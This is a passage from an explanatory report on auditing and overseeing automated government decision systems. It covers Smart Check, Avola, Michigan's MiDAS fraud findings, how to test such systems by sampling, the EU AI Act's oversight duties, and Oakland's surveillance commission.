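The entry for Smart Check marks it as out of use. But a version last changed in September 2025, two years after the pilot, still included the claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected applications better than staff. Both claims were based on tests done before the pilot. A caseworker in another city who was considering a similar tool could mistake them for the pilot's results.

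Rotterdam's entry gives a more candid account of why the city gave up, but it states that the algorithm did not process age. The journalists who tested the model found that age was its most influential input. The entry and the journalists might be describing different versions, since the city rebuilt the model every year, but a reader of the register could not know that.

### Avola: advice that staff may have to argue against

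Avola raises a different problem. Caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use this decision-support tool when they decide whether someone qualifies for welfare. It applies the written eligibility rules without machine learning, and legal experts check that the rules in the software match the law. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the tool, using a made-up name for the municipality.

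The caseworker has the final say. But a legal adviser from a civil society group who took part in the study pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify departures from Avola's advice in writing, for quality staff to check. The study involved only eight people, none of them caseworkers, so it can't show how strong this pressure is. Suppose an official register still lists a former partner at an applicant's address and Avola advises a refusal. A caseworker who knows the partner has left would have to explain why the advice is wrong, but could accept it without any explanation.

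Some control on overrides is reasonable, because two people in the same situation should get the same answer and a caseworker can misread the law. That control would be easier to defend if the municipality knew how often Avola was wrong. According to the municipality's human rights assessment, which the researchers were allowed to read, nobody tracked error rates. When asked which measures it used, the municipality replied that errors do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The public register shows only that the municipality carried out the assessment.

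De Troya and colleagues warn that staff may handle complaints one by one and never notice that several have the same cause. The written justifications could help staff spot these shared causes. If quality staff already read them, they could count how often they agree with the caseworker and note which rule or record was at fault each time. The count would leave out wrong advice that caseworkers had accepted, but it would give the municipality its first figure for Avola's errors.

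## Michigan's fraud findings: testing a system by its results

The municipality using Avola had no figure for its errors. Michigan got one for its unemployment system by having officials who knew the rules re-decide old cases. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, and staff later reversed most of them. MiDAS was a state system that used fixed rules, not machine learning, to detect fraud. No outside body seems to have certified it. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency approved the rules, and its director had the authority to change them or turn them off.

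### How MiDAS found fraud

Fraud under Michigan law requires an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the software looked for each element.

MiDAS looked for overpayments by comparing benefit payments with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. A worker who earned $5,200 in the first five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned $400 in each week of benefits.

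MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, three of which led to a fraud finding even if the claimant had denied intent. These were "I needed the money" and two answers saying, in effect, that someone else had reported or filed for the claimant. Claimants who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, also received a fraud finding.

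Many people had little chance to reply. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits. Those who had chosen paperless contact got an email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. Letters kept going to addresses even after earlier mail had come back undelivered.

A claimant found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and interest of 1 percent a month. If the claimant didn't appeal or pay, the state could take their tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, was billed $7,095 for benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She said she had not known about the questionnaire, although someone had checked her account 22 times before the finding.

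### What was left for staff

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, a 2026 paper, states that no human took part in these decisions. But the court record shows that Cahoo and the other claimants who sued dropped a similar allegation and argued instead that human oversight was cursory. Staff could do every step, including issuing the finding, except generate the questionnaire, but they followed the same decision trees as the software. Those trees had no step for judging whether a claimant meant to deceive anyone.

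Limiting staff discretion was part of the plan. CSG, the contractor that managed the project, recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Staff may have been too lenient, but they may also have known that people often misreport their earnings by mistake.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that nobody had followed his advice. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, conceded that MiDAS had an occasional hiccup but said "it did what we thought it was to do". Her report of no fault was largely true, because the software was following the agency's rules. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, she had the automated findings switched off around August 2015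 because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. Claimants had also sued the agency that April.

### What reviewers found

The agency first re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud. A member of Congress, Sander Levin, pressed for a review of the rest. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed all 62,784 cases from the period in which people had been penalised and had not appealed. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

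| Original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Reviewers were less likely to reverse findings that had gone to an investigator, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. They still reversed 44 percent of the investigated findings. At the end of 2016, Michigan passed a law against penalising anyone over a computer-identified discrepancy unless a person has examined the evidence of intent (MichiganVotes, *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*, 2016). The reversal rates suggest that such a rule helps but is not enough.

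In most reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding based only on an unanswered questionnaire, although some of those claimants may have lied. The 85 percent is therefore the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support, which is the relevant measure for a penalty that requires intent.

Reviewers who knew what counts as fraud could measure the error rate from the case files, without reading any code or knowing why the software had gone wrong. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* recounts that records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press* point to a fault in importing data. The court documents point to the decision trees, and both may have contributed.

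The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in January 2017 the state moved Moffet-Massey to another post. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of due process. A court did not give final approval to a $20 million settlement until January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). In the federal suit, an appeal court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Michigan replaced the whole computer system on 9 November 2026, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026).

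### Deciding a random sample again

Michigan had to review every case to know whom to refund, but it could have estimated the error rate by reviewing far fewer. For a random sample of *n* cases with an error rate *p*, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If staff had reviewed a random 400 of the 40,195 computer findings, about 1 percent, and found an error rate of 85 percent, the margin would have been about 3.5 percentage points. They could have estimated the overall rate at between about 81 and 89 percent.

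To run such a test, staff list every decision from a fixed period and use a random number generator to pick a sample. A colleague removes the system's answer from each file. Officials then decide each case under the same rules, using only the evidence available at the time, and compare their answers with the system's. Hiding the system's answer guards against automation bias. *Governance by Evidence*, a 2025 paper on predictive models and regulation, reports a human audit of 1,000 records in which both the AI's labels and its reasons were hidden.

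Michigan's reviewers knew that every case was a fraud finding from a system the agency had already switched off, so their review was not blind in this way. Knowing this may have made them more willing to reverse findings, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 85 percent reversed, because an unanswered questionnaire is such poor evidence of intent to defraud.

The first 22,427 cases may not have been typical either, since even a large batch can give a misleading rate if it isn't a random sample. If they all belonged to the 40,195 computer findings and the later review left their results unchanged, the reversal rate among the remaining computer findings was only about 74 percent.

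### Invented cases with known answers

Staff can also test a system before it has affected anyone, by entering made-up cases and checking the results against the rules. They need a test copy of the system, so that it doesn't send real notices. The following cases would have been enough to expose MiDAS's main faults:

| Invented claimant | Right answer | MiDAS's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Earned $5,200 in weeks 1–5, then claimed benefits for weeks 6–13; employer reports only the quarterly total | No overpayment | Flag as possible fraud |
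| Was overpaid, denies intent and says someone else filed the claim | Investigate | Fraud |
| Was overpaid, has moved and never gets the questionnaire | Investigate | Fraud |
| Was overpaid, admits lying and says "I needed the money" | Fraud | Fraud |

Without the last row, a system that never found fraud would pass. If the software follows fixed rules, one wrong answer proves a fault, because it will treat everyone with the same facts the same way. A machine-learning system will inevitably make some errors, so staff need enough cases to tell a pattern from a single mistake.

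Changing one fact at a time makes the cause easier to identify. If the first claimant's employer reports wages by week and the flag disappears, staff know the problem is in how the software spreads wages. Staff also need to check the expected answers. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, a 2026 paper on rule-governed decisions, three reviewers separately examined 400 pairs of cases that differed in one piece of evidence. After settling their disagreements, they confirmed the expected decision in 385 pairs and found the answer key wrong in the other 15.

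Invented cases can't show how often real people get a wrong decision. They may also miss faults in live data, such as the failed queries in Allegheny County.

### Cases the system passed and cases staff changed

Michigan's reviewers, like those who check scan-car fines, saw only flagged cases. Errors in unflagged cases can be expensive. A state audit of the pandemic years found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims, including claims by people in prison, according to WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

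Staff therefore need a second random sample, from the cases the system passed. They must weight the two samples before combining them. If a system flags 1,000 cases and passes 9,000, and staff check 100 of each, each error they find among the flagged cases represents about 10 errors, and each one among the passed cases represents about 90.

An override log can add evidence from daily work. For each case, including those where staff agreed with the system, it should record the system's output, the official's decision, the reason, and what happened later, such as the result of an appeal. This depends on the kind of outcome data that Seattle lacks. MiDAS recorded who carried out each step, listing an employee's name or, for automatic steps, the word "batch". But a name did not show that the employee had weighed any evidence, because employees, like the automatic process, followed the decision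 trees.

### How many cases are enough

If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one error, staff need the smallest *n* that brings this below 5 percent:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 85% (MiDAS's computer findings) | 2 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
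| 0.1% | 2,995 |

So anyone who properly re-decided two random fraud findings in the autumn of 2013 would very probably have found a mistake. One mistake would not have proved much, since any system makes some, but in ten cases they could have expected to find eight or nine.

Staff can use similar arithmetic to test a vendor's claim. Suppose the vendor says that at most 1 percent of decisions are wrong, and staff re-decide 100 random cases. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the highest the claim allows, these are the chances of finding various numbers of errors:

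| Errors found in 100 cases | Chance of that many or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.34% |

Two errors are no reason to doubt the vendor, but five would occur less than once in 290 such tests if the claim were true, so the vendor should have to explain them. This does not mean there is a 0.34 percent chance that the vendor is right, because that chance also depends on how believable the claim was before the test. The real error rate also remains uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11 percent. Staff must choose the sample size in advance, because anyone who keeps drawing cases until they find five errors will eventually succeed.

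### What can go wrong with the tests

The calculation assumes staff know the right answer. Suppose the vendor's 1 percent error rate is accurate but reviewers misjudge 3 cases in 100. They will then disagree with the system in about 4 cases in 100, and the chance of five or more apparent errors rises from 0.34 percent to about 36 percent. It is safer to have two officials decide each case separately and a third settle their disagreements. The vendor should also see the disputed cases, since it may point to a rule the officials overlooked.

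A high agreement rate between two officials can be misleading when nearly all cases have the same answer. In *RSI-Prime*, a 2026 paper on training AI models, two reviewers checked 400 records and agreed 99.5 percent of the time on whether each had been identified correctly. But they accepted so many records that they would have agreed about 97 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.83. Officials judging whether a claimant meant to deceive would probably agree much less often.

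Random samples are also an inefficient way to find the people a system has harmed, if there are few of them. In the 2026 paper *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, reviewing a random 5 percent of decisions found 6 percent of the harmed candidates, while reviewing the 5 percent that a bias-detection method ranked most suspect found 55 percent. Michigan's staff could have targeted their search by starting with employers who reported only quarterly wages. But a targeted search overstates the error rate, so staff who want both a rate and a list of victims need to do both kinds of review and keep the results separate.

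Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8 percent of MiDAS's fraud findings were upheld on appeal. That is close to the result of the first review, but it could easily have been very different, since many claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

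A sample large enough for a whole city may include too few people from a small group to estimate that group's error rate reliably. If 100 cases include six disabled claimants and one of the six got a wrong decision, the true error rate for disabled claimants could be anywhere from below 1 percent to above 60 percent. Staff who suspect a problem with one group should draw a separate sample from it, if they are allowed to know who belongs to it.

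Privacy law can also stop staff from opening case files that they don't need for their own work, and a supplier's contract may provide no test copy or forbid publishing the results. A city could address the privacy problem much as Amsterdam did with the journalists' tests, by having a few authorised officials re-decide the sampled cases and report only the counts.

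## The EU AI Act: what the law will require of cities and their overseers

Michigan re-examined its fraud findings under outside pressure. In the EU, the AI Act will require a city that uses AI for such decisions to watch for errors, and to suspend the system if it has reason to think people's rights are at risk. The Act was passed in 2024 and takes effect in stages. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the parts that matter most to cities until 2 December 2027.

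The Act divides its duties between the provider, which makes or supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A city that buys welfare software is a deployer. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it would have been both. The heaviest duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

### Which municipal systems are high-risk

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The most important for cities are public benefits and services, education, emergency calls and some uses of biometrics. The list includes systems that pick out faces in a crowd, but not face checks that only confirm a resident's identity at login.

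The table combines examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services* with two uses, school placement and parking, that readers can check against the annex.

| Municipal use of AI | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging benefit applications for a person to investigate | Yes | A flag can delay or block the benefit |
| Ranking people for social housing or home-care hours | Yes | It affects who gets an essential service |
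| Listening to emergency calls and advising the call-taker | Yes | It helps classify the call |
| Assigning pupils to schools | Yes | The annex lists it |
| Transcribing emergency calls and picking out keywords | No | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Summarising medical reports for a caseworker | No, if the caseworker reviews the reports | It is a narrow preparatory task |
| Reading number plates for parking fines | No | The annex does not list it |

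Smart Check would have counted as high-risk, and so would Seattle's prompts if Seattle were in the EU. A person made the final decision in both cases, but in the Commission's examples the classification depends on whether the AI materially influences that decision. Calling an AI system a support tool, as Gothenburg did with its placement program, would not take it off the high-risk list.

The exemption for summaries depends on how caseworkers use the tool. The Commission assumes that they read the medical reports and not just the summary. The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption, but it must document its reasons and register the system. It cannot claim an exemption for a listed system that profiles people.

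Scan cars are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so its rules on high-risk systems don't help a parking reviewer who doubts the fines for delivery vans. Child-protection scores like Allegheny County's are harder to classify, because an investigation is not clearly a benefit or a service.

Programs that only apply fixed rules, such as MiDAS, probably fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output. But the amending regulation lists expert systems and systems "based on search and optimisation" among AI technologies, so a supplier of school-placement software could not assume that the Act does not apply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) should help with doubtful cases, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.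 The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### How a provider approves its own system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For seven of the eight listed areas, including benefits, education and emergency calls, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside assessor.

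*Annex VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure. The provider checks its own quality management system and compares the system's technical documentation with the Act's requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. A city that buys certified welfare software will therefore normally be relying on the provider's own assessment.

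Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated, unless they have fully applied official standards, in which case they may assess their systems themselves.

Legislators relied on self-assessment because outside certifiers had little experience with risks of this kind. The provider also knows its system best. But a provider that overlooked a problem while building a system may well overlook it again during the assessment. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other areas, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough assessors.

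A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A routine software update may not count as a substantial modification, and changes to a learning system do not count if the provider planned and documented them in advance.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but it does not specify, for example, what a caseworker's screen must show. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. As Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues explain in a paper from the Commission's research centre, these harmonised standards have legal effect once their references appear in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one then gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets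 the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not.

Standards for the Act have been slow to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first in July 2026. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and seems to be the only one so far. It covers how a provider should organise its work, so a company could follow it fully and still sell a system that wrongly refuses benefits, or one whose screens make mistakes hard to notice.

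Whoever writes the remaining standards will largely decide what effective oversight means in practice. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that work more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the standards arrive, providers can use official guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

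The presumption is narrower than the one English courts apply to computers. It concerns whether a system meets the Act's requirements, so it is no evidence that a particular refusal was correct. Under Article 82, the national regulator can order the provider or the city to remove a risk to people's rights even if the system complies with the Act. Showing that a system complies therefore does not fully answer an official who reports a pattern of mistakes.

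### What the provider must build in

The provider's duties on oversight are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
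- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

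These rules would have given Allegheny's screeners a good argument for a display that showed the inputs behind each score. A provider might reply that showing every input would be disproportionate, and the Act does not settle that dispute.

A city can safely halt welfare software only if staff can decide applications without it, because otherwise people who need money will wait. It also matters whether the stop button halts the system for one file or for every applicant. The Act leaves the city to decide who may stop the system.

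### What the city must do

The city's duties are mainly in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The city must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. A manager who forbids overrides, as some did in the Polish job centres, would probably put the city in breach. Giving reviewers only a few seconds per case might also do so, since they would probably lack the necessary support. The article does not require overseers to be able to read code.

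The city must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs, if it controls them, for at least six months. If an appeal against a refusal takes eight months, the log needed to explain the decision may no longer exist, so a city would do well to keep its logs until the time for appeals has passed. The city must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

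Before first using such a system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 of the original Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires the city to describe who might be harmed and how staff will oversee the system. The city must also say what it will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. A careful city could also use the assessment to name the person who may halt the system and explain how staff would handle applications while it is halted.

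The city's strongest duty is to suspend use of the system if it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The city must also tell the provider and the regulator without undue delay. It does not need to prove that the software is faulty.

### A caseworker who suspects a pattern

Suppose it is 2028, and a town has just bought an AI system that recommends whether to grant welfare. A caseworker notices that it keeps recommending refusal for people with irregular working hours, apparently because it treats their best month as their normal income. She has found nine such cases and thinks all of the applicants were entitled to welfare.

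If she is one of the assigned overseers, she should be able to override the recommendation in each case. To report the pattern, she has to tell someone at the town hall, but the Act does not specify whom. The impact assessment may name a person. If it doesn't, she would go to her manager. She should report in writing and include the file numbers, because the town's duty to act depends on what it has reason to believe. A dated report makes it hard for the town to claim later that it had no reason for concern.

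The caseworker's manager might answer that every system makes some mistakes. This objection has some legal basis, because the Act's definition of risk comes from product safety law, where a risk must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. But if colleagues re-decided a random 100 refusals and found 12 of them wrong, the manager would find it much harder to call the risk acceptable. The caseworker can suggest such a test, but no article of the Act entitles her to one.

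If the town accepts that there may be a risk, it must suspend the system and notify the provider and the regulator. The provider must then immediately investigate the cause together with the town. If a malfunction led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, for example because the refusals discriminated against disabled people, it counts as a "serious incident". The town must report the incident to the provider immediately, and the provider must generally report it to the regulator within 15 days of learning of it.

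The regulator can order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. It can also demand the documentation and training data, and it can see the source code if it needs the code to judge conformity and other ways of checking have proved insufficient. It can therefore get the kind of evidence that Kronblad and the sub-postmasters spent years trying to obtain, although the caseworker may never see it.

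If the town does nothing, the staff member can complain to the regulator, as can anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act. EU whistleblower rules protect her when she does. The regulator must take her complaint into account, but she cannot force it to investigate.

Article 86 gives applicants, but not the caseworker, a right to an explanation. A person who receives a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the city to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation might reveal the error if it includes the figure the system used, such as a monthly income of €1,900 for someone who usually earns €1,100, but the city might tell her only that her income was too high. Neither the applicant nor the caseworker can use this article to demand the code, the logs or other applicants' results. The caseworker can order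 the suspension herself only if the town has given her that power.

### What changed in July 2026

Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The stated reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on standards being available. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standard on human oversight is late.

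Systems already in use get more time to comply. The high-risk rules will apply to a system from before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A city that installs a welfare model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply. Even a city that buys the same unchanged model in 2029 could rely on this grace period, because it depends on when the first copy entered the market.

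The amendment also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to everyone who provides or uses AI, whether or not it is high-risk. Employers originally had to make their best efforts to ensure that staff had sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed dropping the employers' duty entirely, but Parliament refused.

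The weaker literacy duty may matter little to people who oversee high-risk systems, because Article 26 will separately require the city to choose competent and trained overseers. It matters more to scan-car reviewers and to social workers who use general-purpose assistants, because it is the Act's main training rule for them. The EU justified weakening the duty mainly by the burden on smaller companies, but the change also applies to large cities with training departments.

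Another amendment could help staff find bias. It now lets cities that use AI process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and they meet strict safeguards. A city that suspects its system of wrongly refusing disabled applicants could use health data to check whether it does, although the law does not require the city to check. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also get documents about a system through the regulator.

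The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86. The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which do not apply until December 2027. Applicants can probably make little use of the right before then.

### Does the Act give staff real authority?

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a paper on public services, found that the Commission's 2021 proposal put little emphasis on what overseers are responsible for. The adopted law improves on the proposal in Article 26, which requires the overseer's employer to ensure competence, training, authority and support. A web guide, *EU AI Act human oversight*, also counts the five abilities listed in Article 14 as an improvement, but the proposal already contained them in almost the same words.

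On paper, the Act does fairly well against the EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight. Article 14 covers the means to intervene and the information overseers need, and Article 26 covers their authority. The fourth condition, that overseers have intentions suited to the role, is hard to legislate. A city that judges caseworkers by how many files they close will weaken those intentions whatever the law requires.

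But the Act does not define "authority", and Article 26 leaves the city free to organise its own staff. A city could appoint two specialists as overseers, which would leave ordinary caseworkers with no formal role even though they meet the applicants. Or it could let caseworkers override the system in single cases but allow only a director to halt it. Both arrangements probably comply. The second is reasonable, because one mistaken caseworker should not be able to stop welfare decisions for a whole town.

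A more basic objection is that human oversight may not work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act relies on oversight with no evidence that it works. This goes too far, given how often Allegheny's screeners avoided following wrong scores. Ben Green argues more persuasively that public bodies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. The Act does not explicitly require this. For benefits software, the provider judges for itself whether people can oversee the system effectively, and a city can appoint trained overseers without testing whether they notice mistakes.

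Cities may also neglect duties they do have. A practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the Act writes in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that many deployers regard their obligations as "the vendor's job". The article is about smaller businesses, but a town with a small IT department could easily make the same mistake. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, but each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined.

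The duty to suspend is probably the Act's greatest help to staff, because it requires only reasonable suspicion, not proof. If Gothenburg's placement program had been a high-risk AI system under these rules, the warnings from headteachers and developers would have been strong grounds for suspending it and notifying an outside regulator. But the city would still have been the first to judge whether those warnings were good enough, and its school administration had already dismissed them.

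## Who can stop a system: local ordinances, commissions, auditors and contracts

The EU AI Act relies largely on a city's own judgement. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, would instead require a government agency to justify a system to the public before using it. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

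Green's first criticism is that people are bad at the oversight these policies require. In most of the research he reviews, people follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. Judges in several American jurisdictions often depart from risk scores, but mostly to detain defendants who would have been released based on their scores.

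His second criticism is that the promise of a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system.

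Wisconsin's supreme court similarly relied on human discretion in 2016. It let judges consult risk scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes decisions, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to influence them.

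He proposes that the agency first publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the people overseeing it can do so effectively. He suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then approve or refuse the algorithm. His model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, as it did when Amsterdam decided to stop Smart Check.

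### Errors that no approval can foresee

The best counterargument to Green comes from Allegheny County, whose results he mentions only briefly. Green's experiments would probably not have caught the failed database queries there, but screeners still investigated many of the families whose scores were wrongly low. Amsterdam's pilot also revealed biases that earlier tests had missed. Someone therefore has to review cases after a system is approved, even if the approval was careful.

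Green accepts part of this. He doesn't want to remove human reviewers, and he asks agencies to track overrides after adoption. But his procedure mainly covers the decision to adopt a system. A log of overrides is useful only if somebody reads it and has the power to act on it.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits published by two American advocacy groups, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that people should be involved both in individual decisions and in deciding whether to adopt a system. They define oversight as actual power to intervene, including by modifying the system, suspending it or ending its use. By that definition, many humans in the loop do not provide oversight. The report is less convincing when it states that human oversight improves outcomes, because it cites Green's paper in support and he argues nearly the opposite. It does acknowledge that research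 has not yet established which techniques work for benefits.

### Oakland's commission and its advice

Since 2018, Oakland, California, has had a law much like the one Green recommends. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires a department that wants a new surveillance technology to submit an impact report and a use policy to the Privacy Advisory Commission. The impact report must cover eleven topics, including any algorithm used, the alternatives the department considered and known failures elsewhere.

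The commission can recommend adoption, changes or rejection, but the city council decides. The council may approve a technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. If the commission takes more than 90 days, the department can go to the council without its recommendation.

A new system may not run before the council votes, except temporarily in emergencies and at very large events. Systems the city already had when the law took effect may run until the vote. Each approved system gets a yearly review, after which the commission can recommend ending its use. If the council withdraws its approval, the city must stop using the system.

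The commission's advice on plate readers had less effect than these rules suggest. Oakland's police use Flock Safety's camera system, which records passing cars and lets police search for them. In December 2025 the council approved a new contract by seven votes to one, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras* reports that the contract is worth $2.2 million over two years, and that about 300 cameras are in use and 40 more are proposed.

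The commission had voted 4–2 against the plan in October because of concerns about data sharing and the vendor, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). In November a council committee also declined to advance it, as reported in Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). Two commissioners resigned because of the commission's and the council's growing emphasis on mass surveillance, according to Local News Matters.

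The objections led to some changes. Kurrant's *Oakland Approves $2.25 Million Contract For Citywide AI Powered Cameras* describes amendments against sharing data with federal agencies and police from other states. But Brian Hofer, a former chair and one of the commissioners who had resigned, had already sued the city, alleging that the police were not following their existing rules against out-of-state access, Oakland North reported. Oakland's ordinance lets anyone sue over a violation, so residents can enforce it when the council doesn't.

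In August 2026 the city had still not signed the contract, according to a local reporter interviewed in *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026). The extra cameras the council had approved had not arrived, but the existing ones were still running despite the commission's objection, possibly under an agreement with the state highway patrol. Nobody interviewed knew why.

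For the yearly review, the police reported about 638 million plate captures in 2025. But none of the eleven items required in the annual report is an error rate. If the cameras misread one plate in a thousand (an invented figure), they would have produced about 638,000 wrong records that year, and the council might never hear of them.

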